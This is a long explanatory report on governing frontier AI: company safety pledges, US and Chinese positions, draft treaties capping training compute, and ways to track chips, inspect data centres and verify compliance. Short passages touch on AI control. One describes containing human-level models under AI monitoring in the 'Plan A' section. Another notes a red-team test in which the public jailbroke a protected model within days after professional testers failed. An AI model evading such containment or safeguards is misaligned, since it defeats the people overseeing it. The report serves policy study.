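Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. In it, the company had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how it would keep them below that point. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do this.

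That last promise is stricter than anything governments have accepted for their own countries. But each company chooses its own threshold, measures its own model and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Companies that fell short have faced only criticism. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in time for Paris, promised a final version by May 2025 and delivered it in August. The same month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its safety report. Google said it was keeping its promises.

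Anthropic had made a similar pledge before Seoul. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it said it would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. The company removed that pledge on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and saw a serious risk of catastrophe. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

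Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Second, evaluation had turned out to be less exact than the company had hoped, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Third, a company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting a model's weights from theft by a government, and the political mood had turned against regulation.

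The first reason, the prisoner's dilemma, is a reasonable one. But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for a company whose rivals keep going. OpenAI and Google had already stated in their policies that they might adjust their safeguards in response to what other developers did.

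On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to supervise safety, the Associated Press reported, and Trump said he would name somebody to oversee the arrangement. An outside auditor would be an improvement on the Seoul commitments, under which companies assess themselves. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it has no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor.

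Domestic law can give such promises more force. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less.

### How well companies have kept their word

The most direct attempt by outsiders to score such promises covers an earlier set, which the Biden administration obtained from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024. In a study published in August 2025, academic researchers turned each promise into a list of specific actions and searched public documents for evidence that the companies had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These figures measure disclosure as much as conduct, because a company with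 excellent security might reasonably say little about it.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have long had to manage the risk of disasters. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would have reached only 52 percent. SaferAI judged what the companies had written and did not test whether they followed it.

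The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers conduct more broadly, and a new edition appeared in summer 2026. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than humans. The institute wants strict limits on AI and chose both the indicators and the experts, so its grades are not neutral, and the order of the companies is more informative than the grades themselves.

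The scores suggest that companies are better at keeping promises to publish documents than promises to secure or restrain their models. Compliance with NATO's spending pledge was easier to measure because every ally reported its spending under one definition, while AI companies have no equivalent figure to report.

### Why the two leading powers resist binding limits

Trump's stated reason is competition with China. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS News in November 2026, according to Khaleej Times. "But I don't wanna put us in a deep second position." He added that China has no guardrails, except that "whatever President Xi says goes". In fact, China has complex rules on how companies may use AI, but they do not limit how powerful a model may become.

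The Trump administration also objects to international bodies in principle. At the Delhi summit its delegate, Michael Kratsios, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The same month, the United States voted against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel on AI, arguing that the UN was exceeding its mandate. In Shenzhen, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

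China has not refused so bluntly. Xi said in the summer of 2026 that AI should be "always under human control", and he called for more laws, monitoring and emergency systems. Since 2023 his government has argued that the UN should lead on AI governance and that every country has an equal right to develop the technology. It objects to rules written by small groups of countries, and to what it calls technological monopolies and coercive measures, mainly meaning American chip controls. A cap on computing power would conflict with these principles if it preserved the American lead. China's position therefore leaves room for binding rules in general, but China has not proposed limiting its own most capable models.

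Supporters of limits reply that competition is a reason to negotiate, because a pause by one country would help its rival, but a limit on both need not leave either behind. Some companies now make this argument themselves. Anthropic has said that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, and OpenAI has joined it in asking for an international watchdog, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. On 23 September the heads of leading AI firms urged the UN to regulate their technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

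The European Parliament wants an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role. It adopted a resolution calling for one in November 2026 by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The model may not reassure Beijing, because the NPT froze a division between countries that had the bomb and countries that did not. The case for a joint limit doesn't completely answer Trump's worry either, because he would also need to know that China was keeping to it, and no existing agreement on AI would let him check.

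## Proposed treaties to limit frontier AI

Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit AI models in ways no government has yet accepted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Their draft is meant to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think learning how could take decades and that building superintelligence sooner could kill everyone.

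The text is called an agreement, but it would be a treaty under the Vienna Convention, which defines treaties regardless of their title. Its fifteen articles do not say how many states must ratify it before it enters into force. Negotiators would have to decide that, and requiring ratification by too many particular states could cause a long delay, as it has for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

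### A council of two

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would decide by consensus, so either government could block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. The council would also adopt amendments, which would bind the other parties even if they had not accepted them.

The draft cites the IAEA's Board of Governors as the model for its council. But no member of that board has a veto, so the board could report Iran in 2026 despite Russian and Chinese opposition. Because the proposed council allows vetoes, it is closer to a UN Security Council with two members.

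A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Its director-general could change the limits on training immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. If researchers discovered a method that halved the computing power needed to train a dangerous model, the director-general could halve the limit the same day, but the old limit would return thirty days later if China refused to confirm the change. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, technical changes stand unless a party objects.

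China would not accept Taiwan, the main maker of AI chips, as a party. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan considers itself bound by the principles of the NPT and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They propose a similar arrangement for chips. Taiwan would have much more to lose than it did with nuclear inspections, because chips are its most important industry. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consensus, so China could stop ASML from selling them to TSMC.

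Most other parts of the draft also have a model in an earlier treaty:

| Part of the draft | Model | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pledge | NPT | Parties must also help, or at least not impede, efforts to stop others |
| Numerical cap | Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Officials can change the cap quickly |
| Register of chips | START, Washington Naval Treaty | Updates at least every 90 days |
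| Monitoring of chip factories | INF Treaty | Covers several stages of production |
| Use of satellites and other national technical means | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Encourages parties to watch non-members too |
| Challenge inspections and disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention | The council must approve each inspection |
| Review conferences | NPT | Every three years instead of five |
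| Withdrawal | Chemical Weapons Convention | Twelve months' notice instead of 90 days |

The withdrawal article is stricter than those in the treaties it is modeled on. A departing state would have to ship its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment abroad or make them permanently inoperable. This would close the loophole that North Korea used when it built up nuclear expertise as an NPT member and then left. But a government determined to leave might keep its chips, and the other members would then have to decide whether to use force.

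### What developers could still train

The draft limits training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), as a substitute for limiting what models can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer must report it in advance and obtain approval |
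| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

A developer planning a run in the middle band would have to submit its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to consent in writing. A French company training a medium-sized model in Paris would therefore need permission from the United States and China. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

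Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed cap of 10²⁴. The cap is deliberately lower than the training compute of the best models of 2025, to leave a margin for better training methods.

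Existing models have a separate limit because developers have already released many powerful ones for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they could stop companies from improving them with large amounts of further training.

The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on ways to spread training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body had prohibited. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would still be allowed. The precedents for these research restrictions are weaker because none is a treaty. They include the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and voluntary guidelines on genetic engineering that scientists adopted after a conference at Asilomar, California,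 in 1975.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, proposes a shorter delay. The project calls the proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when companies would otherwise have built it in 2030. The researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

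Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes its steps. In the late 2020s the two governments agree to locate existing AI chips, take joint control of new ones and put nearly all of them in data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, when models are about as capable as the most brilliant humans, the governments pause development. They keep these models in heavily guarded data centres and use the models to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. If that work succeeds, development of superintelligence resumes around 2040.

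The plan avoids a longer pause because it expects the agreement to break down eventually. It also estimates that each country could hide 1.5 percent of its chips, which might be enough to build a decisive weapon after somewhat more than a decade. Training a dangerous model in secret becomes easier as chips and training methods improve.

The two plans differ most over whether people can safely use human-level AI to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues call doing so an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may be impossible to control. Plan A relies on containing these systems and using other AI systems to monitor them. Its supporters can reply that a pause lasting decades is also a gamble, since few arms control agreements between rivals have lasted that long.

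The proposals also differ on research. Plan A would slow improvements in training methods but require companies to publish their ideas. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic objected that someone could then discover and publish a method that makes superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware. The project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but that it was open to such restrictions if there were political will for them. It also said that Plan S, a stricter alternative included in the scenario, might be better than Plan A.

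### A lighter agreement

The first two stages of MIRI's six-stage path to a full ban could serve as a separate agreement. The United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and announce very large training runs in advance. Common safety standards and a duty to report serious incidents to each other would fit easily into this agreement.

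For example, the United States might tell China that an American company would start a training run above an agreed size the following month. China could not stop the run, but it would be less likely to mistake a sudden surge in computing for preparations for an attack. New START's missile notifications served a similar purpose.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Standards and incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
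| What it forbids | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Models above a rising ceiling, set jointly | Very little, perhaps the first use of certain cyberattacks |
| Who must join | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | The United States and China, with others following their rules | The United States and China |
| Planned delay | Possibly decades | About ten years | None |
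| What supporters must believe | Superintelligence could end humanity, and a long halt would make it safer | Superintelligence is near, and a short delay would be enough to prepare | Accidents and misunderstandings could do serious harm |

The lighter agreement would be worthwhile even for governments that consider superintelligence a fantasy, and they could adopt it as a political commitment. The incident channel and dialogue that Trump and Xi announced in 2026 already resemble parts of it. But companies could follow every common standard and still race to build a model that nobody can control. MIRI would use these measures to prepare for its third stage, in which governments negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The agreement on limits takes effect in the fourth stage, research on safe superintelligence follows in the fifth, and people may build it in the sixth.

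### How a limit would end

Most supporters of a limit on AI expect development to resume eventually, so a treaty imposing one may need terms for ending it. A ban on nerve gas needs no end date because hardly anyone hopes to resume making the gas. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks for precedents in eight cases: START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the BWC, the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the ozone convention with its Montreal Protocol. None states a condition that would end the whole treaty once met. Their final clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early.

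He grades seven ways to decide when to relax a limit, using four criteria. The first two are accuracy, meaning that the condition for relaxing the limit reflects the true level of danger, and verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. The other two are how much freedom governments keep and how well similar clauses have worked.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
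|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

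A deadline is easy to check, but danger does not end on a fixed date, and companies could spend the final years preparing to race. Counting incidents is less useful than the grades suggest. Finke himself notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused harm, and that somebody could stage incidents to keep the limit in place. A good record with old models is also weak evidence about more capable ones.

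Progress in preparedness, which includes both safety research and society's ability to cope, comes closest to measuring the danger, but tests of it can mislead. In one case, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none got it to answer all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limit after the first test would have done so too early.

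Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limit would last five years, while a new organisation drafted conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. The proposal borrows from the 1985 ozone convention, which called for research before the Montreal Protocol imposed cuts, but its restrictions would apply from the start. The weakness is that a government that wanted the limit to end could refuse to agree. New START similarly expired without a successor.

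He would also let a party withdraw after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. For example, a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to train a model at the limit and begin building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, so members who gave notice when construction began could resume training before the outsider caught up. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of doing this.

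MIRI's twelve-month notice period is meant to address a different danger, that a departing state will race ahead. A member with 100,000 H100s that left under Finke's rule could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit within three hours of its notice expiring. As long as the United States and China own most of the chips, a departing member is probably a greater danger than an outsider, which is a reason to prefer the longer notice period. But a government that fears being overtaken may refuse to sign an agreement it cannot leave quickly.

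### Better algorithms

A fixed compute limit becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, then at that rate:

| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 200 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 67 years |
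| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 22 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 10 months |

After five years, the computation needed to train a given model has fallen 243-fold, so a model that once needed a hundred times the legal limit now fits under it. To maintain the original level of protection, officials would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. They would also have to monitor any hardware with more than a fifteenth of an H100's computing power, which would include many gaming computers.

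To address this, the draft would restrict research. If that slowed the improvement to 1.3-fold a year, the compute requirement would fall less than fourfold in five years, and the model would still need 27 times the legal maximum. The cap on training might itself slow research, since many improvements only help in very large models. But progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. The draft therefore depends as much on its research ban as on its numerical cap, and governments would find the ban the hardest part to define.

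### Benefits, the American lead and state power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead. They argue that people could keep using existing models, and that a lead would not help the United States if it built a system that killed everyone. Plan A gives up less. In their introduction to an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Those forecasts are highly speculative, and a government that expects slower progress has less reason to accept the plan.

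Finke estimates that the American lead is only about seven months, but some Americans think it matters a great deal. Anthropic argues that China's government is the one most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule, and that a shortage of computing power is what holds Chinese laboratories back. On that view, an agreement that let China catch up would be dangerous even if nobody cheated. The chance to catch up could also attract China, which Astral Codex Ten expects to welcome an enforced tie in a race it is losing. Whether the United States should accept a tie depends on how it weighs the danger of losing to China against the danger that neither country can control the AI it builds.

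Governments could also abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. Under MIRI's draft, officials would track the employment of some scientists, and a footnote suggests that parties might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. MIRI replies that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence. That is a serious answer for readers who expect somebody to build a controllable superintelligence soon, but for other readers the agreement would create surveillance powers to prevent a danger they consider remote.

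### Other countries and political will

An agreement between the United States and China alone might only help temporarily, because Scher and colleagues think the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect other states to join once those states understand the risks and conclude that they need to act together, and they count on American and Chinese influence to bring in reluctant states. The draft would also generally deny AI chips to non-members, giving states another incentive to join, like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Sanctions would be available if these incentives were not enough.

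Plan A treats the other suppliers as easy to persuade. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. He also criticises a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each side could destroy the other's, for treating the host countries as though they had no say. The history of the chip controls supports his point about bargaining. The Dutch and Japanese governments followed the United States only after negotiations, and they kept their own rules.

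The hardest objection is that the two leading powers do not want a limit. MIRI admits this but believes that leaders would act if they understood the danger. That may be too hopeful, since a leader could understand the argument and reject it, or accept it but fear that the other side would cheat. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that a worried US government would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to make a deal with China. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would favour slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

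Specialists in arms control have also been sceptical. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security concluded in 2022 that a ban on all military uses of AI was probably infeasible, although agreements on particular uses might be possible. Vaynman and Volpe, who have studied dual-use technology, expect agreements to be hardest when inspectors cannot easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology is spread throughout both the economy and the armed forces. AI meets both conditions. A cap on the largest training runs avoids part of this problem because it applies whatever the model is for, but it also restricts the civilian uses that governments most want to keep.

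## How a limit on AI development could be checked and enforced

A government that accepted a cap on training compute would want to know what its rival's chips were being used for. The MIRI draft relies on five kinds of check. Governments would find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, inspect data centres, work out what the chips there are being used for, and look for forbidden research.

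No international body does any of this in 2026, although governments and companies already have some of the tools for other purposes. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling computing hardware, from ready for use to speculative. The table mostly follows those ratings, and its entries on research draw on the MIRI draft.

| Check | Usable in 2026 | Prototype or near-term design | Only proposed |
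|---|---|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | Satellite images, electricity data, sales records | Identity checks on cloud customers | An inventory that rival states share |
| Tracking new chips | Export licences, customs data | Chip registers, location checks by signal delay | Foreign inspectors in chip factories |
| Inspecting data centres | Visits, cameras and seals, as at nuclear sites | Secure links for remote monitoring | International inspectors with a right of entry |
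| Working out what chips do | Billing records, software that recognises training when the operator cooperates | Secure areas on single chips | Tamper-resistant meters, replaying parts of large training runs |
| Checking research | Interviews, some national whistleblower laws | None | Foreign auditors inside companies, asylum for informants |

### Finding existing chips

Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, declare it and put it under monitoring. Companies could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, though some would have to move the chips to a larger data centre and connect remotely.

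Each government would first check its own companies. It could order owners to report their chips, compare the reports with the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers, and send inspectors where the two did not match. Other governments would then check the resulting list of chips against satellite images, electricity data, interviews with technicians and their own intelligence.

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts even before cooling, and the transmission lines for that much power show up on commercial satellite images. Aluminium smelters need similar lines, so inspectors might have to visit smelters to check that none had become a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than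 100 to be hard to find.

The limit of 16 is therefore a compromise between what governments can find and what an owner could do with chips that nobody monitors. One H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40 percent of that speed. Sixteen of them then perform

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

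At that rate they take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft requires approval, and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where it bans training. MIRI's figures of a week and two years are shorter because MIRI assumes the chips run at 50 percent of full speed and use 8-bit numbers, which they process twice as fast.

| H100s | Power for the chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (16-bit, 40%) | When the draft's planners expect to have registered such clusters |
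|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 1 month | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 10 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 5 years | Year 2 |

The five-year figure assumes that the chips run continuously, that the owner adds no more of them, that nobody trains one model across several small clusters, and that training methods do not improve. It applies only to new models. Further training of existing models has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, which sixteen chips would reach in six months, or in about ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions.

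According to the last column of the table, the smallest clusters would also still be missing from the register long after the draft's 120-day deadline. Smuggling makes the count harder, because sales records would place smuggled chips in the wrong location. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories make them. TSMC produces about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues believe only two or three of its plants can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. Inspectors could start at the factories that make processors and memory, then track the parts through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. An AI chip is easy to tell from a phone chip by its large memory and its circuits for multiplying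 matrices.

Under the draft, a government would announce every transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

After a chip is sold, a trusted server could help to verify its location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than ten milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location in a similar way. The method can show that a chip has probably left the country, but not which building it is in, and it depends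 on the owner keeping the chip connected and its software up to date. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government.

A limit on AI development becomes harder to check and enforce as more countries learn to make AI chips. China already has its own supply chain, so foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. Ansari warns that the best technical checks will take about as long to develop as the current concentration of chipmaking may last.

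### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and compare their serial numbers with a register without any new technology. They could also seal equipment and install cameras, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites, where it has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras. Governments already keep permanent inspectors in some private businesses. Two inspectors work at every American nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present.

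No country's inspectors have a right to enter another country's data centres. Scher and colleagues propose continuous monitoring at declared sites and challenge inspections of suspected ones within 24 hours of the council's approval. During those hours, officials could search vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

The hardest sites to check would be military and intelligence data centres, which may hold more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power for purposes other than AI training. The draft would let these sites rely more on automated monitoring and admit foreigners less often. This concession may be the only way to get armed forces to accept the agreement, but it would weaken the checks at the sites a rival would suspect most.

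### Working out what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and the draft would ban only large-scale training. Inspectors would therefore have to tell the two apart, preferably without reading the company's code or its customers' messages.

Physical signs can help inspectors distinguish training a model from running one. In 2025, training required much faster connections between chips, so inspectors could require slow cables in buildings permitted only to run models. Power use and network traffic also differ. Ansari reports that software trained on such signals recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But the operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to disguise the work. Slow cables may also become less useful, because start-ups have already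 trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between computers on different continents.

Inspectors could do a stronger check by repeating some of the work. Suppose a company declares that a group of chips spent March training a model to read medical scans. The company would have saved copies of the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the training data. Inspectors could pick two consecutive copies at random, load the earlier one onto a computer that both governments trust, run the declared training steps and see whether they produce the later one. Researchers have published such methods, but Ansari says they still need research before they would be secure and efficient enough for a treaty.

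The chips could also keep records. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and they would not resist tampering. The H100 also has a secure area that can confirm what software it is running, though when Ansari wrote, this did not work across the many linked chips that a large training run needs. According to a 2024 estimate, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a purpose-built meter, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

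Ansari argues that such devices need not be tamper-proof. IAEA seals can be broken too, but inspectors will probably notice. A meter that reliably showed tampering would warn the other side, even if it could not stop the training.

Until better verification methods exist, the draft's fallback is to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. A shutdown is easy to check but expensive, and companies would lobby hard against it.

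### Checking restricted research

Satellites and meters help least with the draft's ban on certain research, because new ideas give off no heat to detect. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview researchers in both countries, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some companies. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the best models. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people, but not of the roughly 70,000 who attend the main AI conferences.

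Inspectors at medium-sized training runs would provide another check. If they found an unapproved technique in a developer's code, it would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

The draft allows a researcher's own government to supervise the interviews, to prevent misconduct by the foreign officials. But a researcher who knew of a secret project would be unlikely to mention it in front of their own government. The draft therefore provides a confidential channel for whistleblowers, bans retaliation against them, and offers them and their families asylum. Informants have exposed hidden programmes before. Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the scale of the Soviet germ weapons programme, but only after it had been running for more than fifteen years.

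IAEA inspectors already question the operators of nuclear sites, and the EU protects people who report breaches of its AI Act. But no government has agreed to let another question its AI researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that even a full system of checks could miss a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

In a 2023 study, Mauricio Baker argued that governments could make an AI agreement about as easy to verify as the nuclear agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union managed to check. His argument applies to AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, and it depends on governments preparing early. They would have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and set up a partial verification system that they could expand quickly once they wanted a treaty.

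Critics think AI is too different from nuclear technology for the lessons of nuclear history to apply. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw such lessons and lists the main objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, it is digital and hard to detect, and it changes quickly. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by the neutrons its warheads gave off. No instrument can examine an AI model and show to the satisfaction of all experts that it is safe.

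That objection is strongest against limits on what a model can do, such as Plan A's capability ceiling. A cap on training compute avoids the problem because inspectors can measure the number of chips and the amount of computation. Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, as the number of missile launchers was in arms control treaties.

An AI model is easy to copy, whereas a country that wants a second bomb needs more plutonium. Anyone who steals a model can run it without repeating the training. Checks on training therefore work best before a dangerous model exists. After that, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would be more intrusive and might be impossible.

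AI chips differ from nuclear material more in their numbers than in their civilian use, since most of the sites that the IAEA inspects are civilian too. Companies sell AI chips by the million, while a bomb's worth of plutonium is rare and has few legitimate buyers. This difference matters a great deal for a cluster that fits in a cupboard, but little for a data centre the size of a warehouse.

Inspectors could also learn secrets. The data-centre machines they want to examine may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' records and military plans. Managed access, which protects trade secrets at chemical plants, would help only if inspectors could confirm what a chip had been used for without seeing the data, and most methods for that are unfinished.

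Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even where it fails. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. China has a similar objection to a cap on computing power, and better inspectors would not remove it.

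Baker described what governments could achieve if they prepared, but by 2026 they had done little to prepare. They would verify an AI treaty signed today mostly through satellite images, paperwork and on-site inspections. These methods might reveal a huge secret data centre, but probably not a few hundred hidden chips.

### How much monitoring would be enough

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses game theory to estimate how good the monitoring would have to be. It is a working paper that a single economist published in November 2026, and its payoffs are illustrative, not estimates of what any government wants.

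In the main example, two countries agree to pause AI development for 36 months when one is six months ahead. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly continued, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so the leader's response window is 12 months at the start. Catching up would take twice the original gap because the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as it gets closer.

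| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other finds out too late | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

If monitors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes development and both end up with 1.0. Cheating is therefore a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0, and it stops being attractive once the chance of detection within the window reaches about 32 percent. Gan turns this into a monthly rate of findings:

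minimum rate = temptation to cheat ÷ response window

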